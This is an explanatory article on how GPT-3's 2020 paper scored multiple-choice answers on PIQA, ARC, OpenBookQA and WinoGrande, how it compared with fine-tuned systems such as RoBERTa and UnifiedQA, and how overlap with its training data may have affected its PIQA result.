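# GPT-3's 2020 results on PIQA, ARC, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande

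## How GPT-3 was given multiple-choice questions

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its developers, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), reported its results on more than two dozen benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare systems. Four of them test common sense and school science. PIQA covers everyday physical knowledge, ARC and OpenBookQA consist of school-level science questions, and WinoGrande requires choosing which of two nouns makes sense at a given point in a sentence. GPT-3 beat the best recorded score on PIQA and trailed the leading systems on the other three. The PIQA result drew notice because OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 on the task, while the previous record holder had been trained on thousands of PIQA questions.

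All four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but GPT-3 computes probabilities for text and has no built-in way to choose an option. The researchers used those probabilities to select answers, with one rule for PIQA, another for the science questions in ARC and OpenBookQA, and a third for WinoGrande.

### The model and its training text

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these weights, or parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens.

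Most of GPT-3's training text came from the web. A filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the training mix, and WebText2, a smaller collection that OpenAI gathered by following links, supplied 22%. Two collections of books made up 16% and English Wikipedia about 3%. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. They ran all eight models on the benchmarks, which shows how much scores depend on model size.

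### Fine-tuning, and the zero-, one- and few-shot settings

In 2020 the usual way to get a high score was fine-tuning, which means further training a model's weights on labelled examples of one task. In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned three earlier models. Each model processed the question together with one of the two solutions and produced a number, then did the same for the other solution. A softmax function turned the two numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Training on more than 16,000 labelled questions adjusted the weights towards giving the correct solution the higher probability.

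Brown and colleagues did not change GPT-3's weights and varied only the text in its input. The zero-shot input contains the question, with an instruction for some tasks, but no solved examples. The one-shot input adds one solved example before the question, and the few-shot input adds K examples, where K is 50 for PIQA, ARC and WinoGrande and 100 for OpenBookQA. The researchers drew new examples at random from the benchmark's training questions for each test question, so scores vary slightly between runs.

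GPT-3's context window, the longest input the model can take, limits K. It holds 2,048 tokens. Based on the averages Bisk and colleagues give, a PIQA question and one solution total about 29 words. Fifty of these examples would take roughly 1,450 words, and many words take more than one token, so not many more examples would fit.

Each solved example in the few-shot input consists of a question and its correct answer, without the wrong options. For PIQA, the input amounts to a list of fifty household tips that work, followed by the start of a fifty-first. A fine-tuned system instead learns from thousands of pairs of tips, each with one labeled good and the other bad. The few-shot setting therefore uses far less task data than fine-tuning, but it still uses some, and Brown and colleagues consider the one-shot and sometimes even the zero-shot setting the fairest comparison with people.

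### PIQA: the average log-probability per token

The options never stand side by side in GPT-3's input. The researchers appended one option to the question, read off the probability that the model gave to each of its tokens, and then started again with the next option. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the part of the answer that precedes it:

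P(answer | question) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here q is the question, a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer, and the vertical bar means "given". Choosing the option with the most probable text is called likelihood scoring. The model writes nothing, so it cannot give an answer outside the list or decline to answer. The procedure always selects an option, even if the model gives all of them a tiny probability.

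Raw products have an obvious flaw. Every factor is at most one, so each extra token lowers the total, and short answers tend to win for being short. For most tasks, PIQA among them, Brown and colleagues corrected for this by taking the logarithm of each token's probability and averaging over the length of the answer:

score = (1/n) × [log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

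In an invented example, one answer has five tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The natural logarithms sum to −8.05 and −12.04, so the short answer scores higher on the product of the token probabilities. The average logarithms per token are −1.61 and −1.20, so the long answer scores higher on that measure.

The correction has its own weaknesses. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note on common scoring rules, points out that an average per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes it awkward for comparing models. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* found that dividing by length often overcorrects and favours long answers. This is plausible because the later words of a long phrase are often predictable from the earlier ones, which raises the average.

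Solution length should matter little on PIQA, because Bisk and colleagues found that correct and incorrect solutions have nearly identical length distributions. The two solutions differ by an edit of one or two words in roughly 60% of the questions.

Brown and colleagues print a PIQA item of this kind, which asks how to apply sealant to wood. Both solutions start with "Using a brush," and end by saying to continue until the wood is saturated. In the middle, the correct solution has "brush on" where the incorrect one has "drip on". The table below uses invented numbers, not GPT-3's, to show the arithmetic, and for simplicity it counts each word and punctuation mark as one token.

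| Part of the answer | Tokens | Log-probability with "brush" | Log-probability with "drip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a brush, | 4 | −9.00 | −9.00 |
| brush / drip | 1 | −3.22 (probability 0.04) | −6.21 (probability 0.002) |
| on | 1 | −1.20 (probability 0.30) | −2.30 (probability 0.10) |
| sealant | 1 | −1.61 (probability 0.20) | −1.61 (probability 0.20) |
| the remaining words and full stop | 11 | −14.00 | −14.50 |
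| Sum | 18 | −29.03 | −33.62 |
| Average per token | | −1.61 | −1.87 |

The opening words contribute the same amount to both scores because the two texts are identical until the word that changes. Nearly all of the difference comes from that word and the one straight after it. Later words can also differ slightly in probability because the text before them differs. The "brush" answer has the higher average, so it counts as GPT-3's choice. Both answers have 18 tokens, so averaging does not affect the order, and the raw product of the token probabilities would also be higher for "brush", by a factor of about a hundred.

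In this example, "brush on" may be a more common phrase than "drip on", whatever the question. If so, the correct answer would have an advantage unrelated to sealant or wood, and averaging over length would not remove it.

### ARC and OpenBookQA: the ratio

For the science questions Brown and colleagues used a rule that does address how common a phrase is. They divided the probability of the answer after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt:

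score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer: ")

The neutral prompt was "Answer: " or the shorter "A: ", which signals that an answer should follow but gives no hint of the subject. The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so a stock phrase doesn't score higher just because it is likely after any text. The division also removes much of the length problem, because a long answer has a low probability in both the numerator and the denominator.

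Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, explain why the correction is needed. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including all the ways of wording the same idea. When GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America, with "USA" and "Canada" as the options, it gives "USA" the higher probability. If the first option is "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability. This happens because most of the probability for the right country is now on wordings that are not among the options, even though the model's information about populations is the same.

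The ratio could change the outcome on one ARC question. George wants to warm his hands by rubbing them, and the question is "Which skin surface will produce the most heat?" The options are dry palms (the correct answer), wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion. The probabilities below are again invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Option | Probability after the question | Average log-probability per token | Probability after "Answer: " | Ratio |
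|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry palms | 400 in a million | −3.91 | 20 in a billion | 20,000 |
| wet palms | 600 in a million | −3.71 | 60 in a billion | 10,000 |
| palms covered with oil | 80 in a million | −2.36 | 10 in a billion | 8,000 |
| palms covered with lotion | 60 in a million | −2.43 | 10 in a billion | 6,000 |

With these numbers, the raw probability selects "wet palms", which is the more likely phrase even without the question. The average per token selects "palms covered with oil", because the phrase's low probability is averaged over four words. The ratio selects "dry palms", because the question makes that phrase 20,000 times more likely. The model would be right only under the ratio, although its probabilities are the same in all three cases.

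With other invented numbers, the ratio would pick the wrong answer instead. A very rare phrase has a tiny probability in the denominator, so a small increase in the numerator produces a large score. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of how likely an answer is on its own vary wildly, and they preferred a neutral prompt fitted to the task.

Brown and colleagues used the ratio for ARC, OpenBookQA and a reading test called RACE because it raised accuracy on their development questions, and kept the average elsewhere. EleutherAI notes that they give no other justification. Brown and colleagues also did not publish GPT-3's scores on these benchmarks under the average, and Holtzman and colleagues later showed that the choice of rule can change a score considerably.

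### WinoGrande: the probability of the rest of the sentence

WinoGrande needs a different procedure because its options are nouns in the middle of a sentence. The item that Brown and colleagues print concerns Johnny, who is on a new keto diet and likes fruits more than vegetables because one or the other "are saccharine". The dataset's answer is fruits. The researchers made two versions of the sentence, one with each noun in place, and compared the probability of the words that come after the noun:

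score = P(rest of the sentence | beginning of the sentence, noun)

The GPT-3 paper calls this "partial evaluation" and takes it from OpenAI's work on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The method goes back to *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018), which applied it to the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older and smaller test of the same type as WinoGrande. One sentence in that test is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Trinh and Le replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and checked which version made "is too big" more probable.

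An alternative is to compare the probabilities of the two complete sentences. That full score equals the partial score multiplied by the probability of the beginning, which is the same for both versions, and by the probability of the noun that follows. The noun's probability can bias the comparison, because a model may assign "fruits" a higher probability than "vegetables" after "because the" for reasons unrelated to sweetness, and the word that determines the answer comes later. Partial evaluation leaves this factor out. It also scores the same words in both versions, so neither their number nor their rarity can favour one noun.

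The evidence for partial scoring is modest. On the 273 questions of the Winograd test, Trinh and Le got 56.4% with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring from one model, and the same score with both methods from another. Full scoring did better on a set of 60 pronoun questions, which they attributed to the set's small size. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) repeated the comparison with GPT-2 on the Winograd questions and got 0.59 with partial scoring and 0.53 with full scoring.

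### Development set and test server

Benchmark makers usually divide their questions into a training set, a development set with public answers for trying out settings, and a test set for the final score. The test answers for ARC and OpenBookQA are also public, and Brown and colleagues report scores on those test sets. The makers of PIQA and WinoGrande kept their test answers hidden, so to get a test score, researchers have to submit their model's answers to a test server, which marks them.

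GPT-3 was often too large to run on the benchmarks' test servers. Brown and colleagues managed to submit results for a few benchmarks, including PIQA, but submitted only the largest model's few-shot results. GPT-3's 82.8% on PIQA is one of these test-server scores. Its zero-shot and one-shot PIQA scores, and all the PIQA scores of the seven smaller models, come from the development set of 1,838 questions. All the WinoGrande scores also come from a development set, which has 1,267 questions.

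This matters because tuning settings on a set of questions can inflate the score on those same questions. On PIQA, the largest model's few-shot score was 82.3% on the development set, half a percentage point below its score on the hidden answers, so there is no sign of inflation. No such comparison exists for WinoGrande. Nobody can now submit new PIQA results to the leaderboard site used for the original comparison, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which ran it, announced that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025 and stop accepting submissions.

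## The scores, and the fine-tuned systems they were compared with

GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned record on PIQA by 3.4 percentage points and fell between 7 and 27 points short of the records on ARC, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande. These gaps depend on both the questions and the systems that held the records. PIQA was six months old, and a model with 355 million parameters held its record, while models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters held the others.

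### Where the questions came from

Each PIQA question consists of a goal and two solutions. For the goal of making an outdoor pillow, both solutions are to blow into something and tie it with a rubber band, but one uses a trash bag and the other a tin can.

Bisk and colleagues paid crowd workers to write the questions. In early trials, the workers chose their own tasks and tools, and mostly thought of kitchen or garage items such as forks and hammers. The researchers then gave each worker a page for inspiration from instructables.com, a website where people post instructions for making and repairing things. The worker wrote a goal, a solution that works and a "trick", which sounds reasonable but fails. Workers often made the trick by editing the solution slightly, for example by adding a negation, changing a number or swapping one object for another. Other workers then checked the questions,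 and the researchers dropped those with low agreement. Many of the dropped questions needed expert knowledge, such as woodworking terms.

People who write wrong answers tend to leave traces of style in them, which a model can learn to spot without knowing anything about the objects involved. Bisk and colleagues used a filter called AFLite to remove questions with such traces. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on 5,000 questions and used it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. They then trained simple classifiers on random subsets of these questions to predict the correct solution from the numbers. AFLite discarded the questions whose correct solutions were too easy to predict this way.

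This left more than 16,000 questions for training, about 2,000 for development and about 3,000 for testing. Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned three models. RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained on more data, scored highest on the test set, with 77.1%. BERT scored lowest, with 66.8%, which is unsurprising because the filter had removed the questions that were easiest for it.

Human accuracy was 94.9%, based on a majority vote among workers who had scored at least 90% in a qualifying round, not on a typical person working alone. Bisk and colleagues found that some apparent mistakes were correct answers that took a web search to verify. They thought it reasonable to expect that models trained on large web crawls would eventually outperform people.

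ARC consists of questions from American science exams for grades 3 to 9, most of them with four options. Its makers tested simple word-statistics and text-search programs on the questions, then put those the programs could not answer in the Challenge set and the rest in the Easy set. One Easy question asks what is most likely to cause a fever, and the answer is bacteria in the bloodstream.

OpenBookQA also has four options per question. It is named after the small "book" of elementary science facts that comes with the questions. Working out whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, for instance, requires the book's fact that metals conduct and the everyday knowledge that armor is made of metal.

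For WinoGrande, crowd workers wrote sentences with a gap and two nouns that could fill it. In one, a man never visits the speaker's home and the speaker always goes to his house "because the _ is smaller", where the missing word is "home". AFLite, the filter used for PIQA, comes from this benchmark and made WinoGrande much harder than the older Winograd test. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), models had passed 90% on the Winograd test, but the best one in the original WinoGrande study reached 79.1%, against 94% for people. WinoGrande also has five training sets, ranging from 160 to 41,000 examples (*Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, 2020), so researchers can measure how much a model gains from more task data.

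### The scores

The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, in per cent, beside the best fine-tuned score that Brown and colleagues cite.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned | Few-shot minus fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 79.4 | +3.4 |
| ARC Easy | 25 | 68.8 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 92.0 | −21.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 25 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 | −27.0 |
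| OpenBookQA | 25 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 | −21.8 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 | −6.9 |

GPT-3 also trailed the fine-tuned systems on two tests of choosing the right ending for a text. Its few-shot score was 79.3% on HellaSwag, compared with 85.6% for the fine-tuned system, and 87.7% on StoryCloze, compared with 91.8%.

GPT-3 scored 82.8% on PIQA in the few-shot setting, with 50 solved PIQA questions in its input, though people often quote the score as zero-shot. Brown and colleagues marked all their PIQA scores with an asterisk because of possible contamination, meaning that the training data may have included text from the benchmark.

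"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives GPT-3's zero-shot score on PIQA as 81.0% in the text and in the appendix's full list of results, but as 80.5% in the summary table. The one-shot score beside it in that table is also 80.5%, so a copying error seems likely, and 81.0% is the better-supported figure.

Brown and colleagues also give two values for the earlier PIQA record, 79.4% in the main text and 77.1% in the appendix. The lower one is the test score that Bisk and colleagues reported for RoBERTa. Brown and colleagues attribute the higher one to a fine-tuned RoBERTa too, but they cite no source. It is slightly above RoBERTa's 79.2% on the development set and could come from a later leaderboard entry.

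GPT-3's few-shot score exceeds the two values by 3.4 and 5.7 points. On a test of about 3,000 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance.

The zero-shot result is less secure. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 set a new record on PIQA in every setting, but the zero-shot and one-shot scores come from the development set, where RoBERTa scored about two points higher than on the test set. On the development set, GPT-3's zero-shot lead over RoBERTa is 1.8 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so this lead could be partly luck. Still, with no solved examples in its input, GPT-3 matched a fine-tuned model.

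### What solved examples added

Solved examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 much more on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande than on the other benchmarks. From zero-shot to few-shot, its score rose 7.8 points on OpenBookQA and 7.5 on WinoGrande, but only 1.3 on ARC Easy and 0.1 on ARC Challenge. On the PIQA development set, it rose 1.3 points to 82.3%.

On both parts of ARC, GPT-3 did slightly better with one example than with fifty. These differences are too small to interpret, because the Challenge test has only about a thousand questions. OpenBookQA's test has 500, so GPT-3's gain of 7.8 points there is 39 more correct answers. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

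Brown and colleagues do not explain why the benchmarks differ. The examples may mainly convey the form of the task. On PIQA, fifty household tips add little to what GPT-3 can infer from the goal, and they rarely contain the fact needed to answer the next question. On WinoGrande, the benefit of examples depended on model size. The 2.7-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 points from them, the 13-billion-parameter model gained 2.1, and the largest gained 7.5.

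### What size added

The smallest of the eight models has 125 million parameters, and the largest has 1,400 times as many. Over that range, zero-shot accuracy on PIQA rose from 64.6% to 81.0%, an average of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in size. The next table shows four of the models, each roughly ten times the size of the one before. Its PIQA scores are all from the development set.

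| Benchmark and setting | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, zero-shot | 64.6 | 75.1 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| PIQA, few-shot | 64.3 | 74.3 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| ARC Easy, few-shot | 42.7 | 59.1 | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| ARC Challenge, few-shot | 25.5 | 36.7 | 44.8 | 51.5 |
| OpenBookQA, few-shot | 37.0 | 50.6 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| WinoGrande, few-shot | 51.3 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 77.7 |

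Gains on PIQA slowed as the models grew, which the average doesn't show. Zero-shot accuracy rose by 10.5 points between the first two models in the table, but only by 3.4 and 2.5 points in the next two steps. From 1.3 billion parameters upwards, the gain is a little under 3 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would have to be about 100,000 times the size of GPT-3 to match the human score. Brown and colleagues call the scaling on PIQA "relatively shallow", so GPT-3 set its record on the benchmark where extra size helped least, apart from the last step on ARC Easy. Gains on WinoGrande did not slow in this way. The smallest model scored close to chance, and each step in the table added between 8 and 11 points.

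Readers disagreed about what these curves implied for larger models. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* immediately after the results came out. In the comments, nostalgebraist listed PIQA and OpenBookQA among the tasks where few-shot accuracy had mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters and where a larger model seemed unlikely to catch up with fine-tuned systems. ARC and WinoGrande looked more encouraging. The commenter dxu replied that a flat curve can still turn upwards, and pointed to arithmetic and several reading tasks where accuracy barely changed among smaller models and then jumped. Nostalgebraist thought many of these jumps were noise.

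"Mostly flat" fairly describes PIQA, where GPT-3 already led the fine-tuned systems. It fits OpenBookQA less well, because accuracy still rose by 4.6 points in the last step. None of dxu's examples came from the four benchmarks, so they show only that sudden gains can happen on other tasks.

### The systems that held the records

UnifiedQA, a question-answering system from Ai2 that appeared in the same month as GPT-3, held the ARC and OpenBookQA records. Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*, started from T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that takes text as input and outputs text. They trained it on nine question-answering datasets with at least 300,000 labelled questions in total, including the training questions of ARC and OpenBookQA. They then fine-tuned it again, separately for each benchmark, to get the record scores.

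UnifiedQA had two further advantages over GPT-3. Its input contained all the options, so it could compare them, whereas GPT-3 processed each option separately. In the runs that set the records, its input also contained passages that a search program had retrieved from a collection of science texts. Brown and colleagues do not mention these passages when they compare the scores, although they separate systems with and without retrieval in their results on factual questions.

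Khashabi and colleagues also published scores without retrieval, which make a closer comparison with GPT-3 possible.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, few-shot | UnifiedQA with passages | UnifiedQA without passages | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 70.1 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 16.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.5 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 23.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.4 | 87.2 | 86.0 | 20.6 |

Retrieval therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gap on ARC Easy and much less on the other two. Training on the benchmark's own questions doesn't explain all of the rest either. When Khashabi and colleagues left OpenBookQA out of the training data, UnifiedQA still scored 77.8% on it without passages, 12 points above GPT-3. However, that version was still trained on other multiple-choice science questions, including ARC's.

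Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) set the WinoGrande record in a smaller project, *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of T5 because they lacked the computing power for the largest one. They split each sentence at the gap, put one of the two nouns at the start of the second half, and trained the model to output "entailment" if the noun was right and "contradiction" if it was wrong. At test time they chose the noun that gave "entailment" the higher probability.

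Lin and colleagues' 84.6% is a test-set score, while GPT-3's 77.7% comes from the development set. On the development set they scored 85.4%, which widens the gap from 6.9 to 7.7 points. But they used that set to decide when to stop training, so 85.4% may be slightly too high.

No model of this size held the PIQA record, and Khashabi and colleagues did not test UnifiedQA on PIQA. RoBERTa is the only fine-tuned model with published scores on all the benchmarks, and GPT-3's results look much more alike when compared with RoBERTa's. GPT-3's few-shot score was 5.7 points higher on PIQA, using the test score from Bisk and colleagues, and 0.2 points higher on ARC Easy. It was about 1 point lower on WinoGrande, 4 points lower on ARC Challenge and 10 points lower on OpenBookQA. Much of the contrast between GPT-3's record on PIQA and its large deficits elsewhere therefore comes from differences in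 the strength of the fine-tuned models it was compared with, but not all of it, because GPT-3 also did best on PIQA when compared only with RoBERTa.

### Whether the comparison was fair

In the post itself, nostalgebraist objected to the emphasis on benchmark scores. Nostalgebraist saw GPT-3 as a larger GPT-2 and thought most of the paper went to showing that a huge model could roughly match much smaller fine-tuned ones. Nostalgebraist also saw little practical appeal in few-shot testing because, in their experience, a few days spent preparing labelled examples gave better results than any method without them, and fine-tuning needed far less computing power.

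The usual reply is that GPT-3 used far less task data. On PIQA, its input included 50 questions from the dataset, while RoBERTa was fine-tuned on more than 16,000. A single GPT-3 model also handled every benchmark, while fine-tuning normally produces a separate model for each.

WinoGrande's training sets of different sizes let us measure this. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached 71.8% on the development set when trained on the smallest set, of 160 examples. GPT-3 reached 73.2% with one example and 77.7% with fifty. The fine-tuned model passed GPT-3's fifty-example score only with the middle-sized training set, reaching 78.8%. GPT-3 got more out of a few dozen examples, but the fine-tuned model had about one-sixtieth as many parameters and scored higher once it had enough labelled data, which supports nostalgebraist's practical point.

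On PIQA's development set, a fine-tuned RoBERTa with 355 million parameters scored 79.2%. GPT-3, which was not fine-tuned, scored 70.2% zero-shot at nearly the same size. The smallest GPT-3 model to beat RoBERTa had 13 billion parameters, almost forty times as many, and scored 79.9% few-shot.

Parameter counts overstate the difference in training computation, because OpenAI trained its models on relatively little text for their size. Brown and colleagues estimate that the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model took about as much computation to train as RoBERTa. That GPT-3 model scored 75.6% zero-shot on PIQA, about 4 points below RoBERTa, and 62.6% few-shot on WinoGrande, more than 16 points below RoBERTa's test score.

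Nostalgebraist later reviewed the post and withdrew some of it, including the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable in 2020. Nostalgebraist still objected that using 175 billion parameters to match BERT was an underwhelming result, but admitted having misread the few-shot scores as a way of studying the model, and realising only when OpenAI began to offer access to GPT-3 that the company meant people to use it with few-shot prompts.

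Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 for future work, so their results don't show how much of its performance was due to the model and how much to the method. GPT-3 might have trailed on ARC and OpenBookQA because it lacked the knowledge, or because prompting it with solved examples and scoring answers by likelihood did not bring that knowledge out.

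## Why the PIQA result was marked for possible contamination

Brown and colleagues put an asterisk beside GPT-3's PIQA scores because 29% of the development questions shared wording with the training data, and the model did better on those questions than on the rest. They could not establish whether GPT-3 had memorised text that gave the answers away or whether these questions were easier. Later studies of other models found the same pattern on PIQA but have not established the cause either.

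### The filter and its bug

Before training GPT-3, the researchers tried to remove benchmark text from the training data. Their program looked for sequences of 13 words that appeared both in a training document and in the development or test set of any benchmark they planned to use, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It cut out each match and a 200-character window around it, which split the document into pieces. It then discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters and dropped any document split into more than ten pieces. Sequences found in more than ten training documents stayed in, because most were stock phrases or legal boilerplate.

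A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Brown and colleagues found the bug only when they checked for overlaps after training, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

The bug probably explains only part of the overlap with PIQA. Even a working filter for 13-word matches would miss shorter ones, and the later check counted matches of eight words.

### The check after training

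For this second check, the researchers set a sequence length N of 8 to 13 words for each benchmark, based on the length of its shortest questions. They counted a question as overlapping if any N consecutive words in it also appeared in a training document. They then recalculated GPT-3's accuracy on the remaining questions, the clean subset.

OpenAI designed the check to flag too many questions rather than too few. It covered all the documents collected for training, but GPT-3 trained on only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl pages. Some flagged questions may therefore overlap only with pages that the model never processed.

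The table shows the few-shot results, with accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | N | Questions | Overlapping | Accuracy, overlapping | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 8 | 1,838 | 526 (29%) | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 8 | 500 | 31 (6%) | 58.1 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| ARC Easy | 11 | 2,268 | 89 (4%) | 77.5 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 12 | 1,144 | 31 (3%) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
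| WinoGrande | 13 | 1,267 | 0 | – | 77.7 | 77.7 |

On PIQA, GPT-3 correctly answered about 473 of the 526 overlapping questions and about 1,040 of the 1,312 clean ones, so its error rate was about twice as high on the clean questions. Its overall accuracy was 82.3% (1,513 of 1,838). Accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower on the clean questions than on the overlapping ones, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

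No other benchmark in the table shows a comparable drop. GPT-3 scored slightly higher on the clean subsets of OpenBookQA and ARC Challenge than on the full sets, and 0.3 points lower on the clean subset of ARC Easy. Thirty-one overlapping questions are too few to show whether overlap helped or to change the overall score much. WinoGrande had no overlaps, though its 13-word sequences are harder to match than PIQA's eight-word ones. OpenBookQA, which was also checked with eight-word sequences, had about a fifth of PIQA's overlap rate.

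### Why hidden answers do not rule out contamination

Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's training data included some of the web pages that PIQA's crowd workers had used to write their questions. GPT-3 could not have learned the test answers from a published answer key, because PIQA's makers kept the answers hidden and released the test set after OpenAI had assembled the training data.

They do not explain how such a page could help, but the scoring method suggests a way. Suppose a worker copied a correct solution from a page and changed one word to make the incorrect one. Training on that page would have raised the probability of the original wording, giving it an advantage at the changed word when likelihood scoring compares the two versions. GPT-3 could then choose correctly without having seen the two solutions side by side or a label marking the correct one.

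Hiding the test answers does not prevent this kind of contamination, so the 82.8% score from the test server could be inflated too. Brown and colleagues report that the development and test sets had similar levels of overlap with the training data.

Not every match would help in this way. The two solutions to a PIQA question often differ by only a word or two, so an eight-word match may cover only the goal or wording that both solutions share. Such a match could still give the model more exposure to the topic, but it would not directly favour either solution.

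The older Winograd test, whose GPT-3 score also has an asterisk, is a more direct case of contamination. The researchers found 132 of its questions in the training data, though in a different format from the one they used for testing. For PIQA, they report finding source pages, not the questions themselves.

### Memorised answers or easier questions

Brown and colleagues suspected that the overlapping PIQA questions were simply easier, because a model 25 times smaller than GPT-3, with much less capacity to memorise text, showed a similar drop on the clean subset. Memorisation should have caused a smaller drop in the smaller model. They acknowledged that they could not prove their explanation, so they kept the asterisk.

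The explanation is plausible because advice that a worker copied from a website is likely to be common, and a model could learn it from many other pages. Copied sentences may also read more naturally than invented ones, which would make an awkward edit easier to detect.

The smaller model's result is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. To do better on PIQA, a model only has to assign slightly more probability to the original wording than to the edited one. A fairly small model may manage that even if it can't recite the page, although larger models do reproduce more of their training text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model completed 0.26% of short English passages from its training data word for word, while the 405-billion-parameter model completed 1.13%.

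Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, also found that larger models do not always benefit more from overlap. On PIQA, larger versions of Llama 1, an earlier Meta model, seemed to benefit slightly less than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that the larger models had less room to improve because they already did well on the clean questions. Either memorisation or easier questions could therefore explain a similar drop in a small model.

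Training GPT-3 again without the overlapping pages would test the two explanations directly, but such experiments are expensive. Singh and colleagues cite a smaller experiment by other researchers, who trained 124-million-parameter models with and without contaminated text and found modest improvements from contamination, though models that small may not behave like GPT-3.

### Whether GPT-3 still held the record

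GPT-3's 79.3% on the clean subset is not comparable with RoBERTa's earlier record of 79.4%, because RoBERTa's score on the same 1,312 clean questions is unknown. The closeness of the two scores therefore doesn't show that contamination accounts for GPT-3's whole lead.

If the overlapping questions are easier for every model, RoBERTa's score would also be lower on the clean subset. If it fell by 3 points, as GPT-3's did, it would be 76.4%, and GPT-3 would still lead by 2.9 points. If RoBERTa did equally well on the overlapping and clean questions, GPT-3's lead would disappear. The check is compatible with either outcome.

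### Later checks on PIQA

Singh and colleagues tested four ways of measuring overlap on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models. They calculated the "estimated performance gain", which is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean subset. By this measure, GPT-3's gain on PIQA was 3 points. The largest Llama 1 model, with 65 billion parameters, had a gain of at least 10 points. The gain on PIQA was statistically significant for all seven models under all four methods.

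The estimated amount of contamination depended heavily on the minimum length of a match. In Llama 1's training data, Singh and colleagues found matches of at least eight tokens for 67.9% of the PIQA questions, but matches of at least ten tokens for only 33.8%. With the ten-token minimum, the estimated gain for the largest model never exceeded about 4 points. Singh and colleagues concluded that Brown and colleagues had probably defined contamination too strictly, which may explain why it seemed to have little effect on most of GPT-3's scores. The eight-token minimum was looser, since eight tokens are usually fewer than eight words, but it would also match ordinary phrases more often.

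They also examined where in a PIQA question the matches occurred. Matches in the correct answer predicted which questions inflated the score better than matches anywhere in the text did. This suggests that copied wording helps through likelihood scoring, though they call the evidence preliminary. They add that even unrelated text could make a correct answer more probable, and question whether that is contamination or a weakness of the scoring method.

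Meta used a similar method for Llama 3. Its researchers measured the share of each question's tokens that belonged to eight-token sequences also found in the training data, and counted the question as contaminated if that share exceeded a threshold. The next table compares their results for the 405-billion-parameter model with those of the GPT-3 check. Gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-3: overlapping | GPT-3: gain | Llama 3: contaminated | Llama 3: estimated gain |
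|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 29% | 3.0 | 55% | 8.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 6% | −0.5 | 21% | 2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 0% | 0.0 | 6% | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 2% | 0.1 | 85% | 14.3 |

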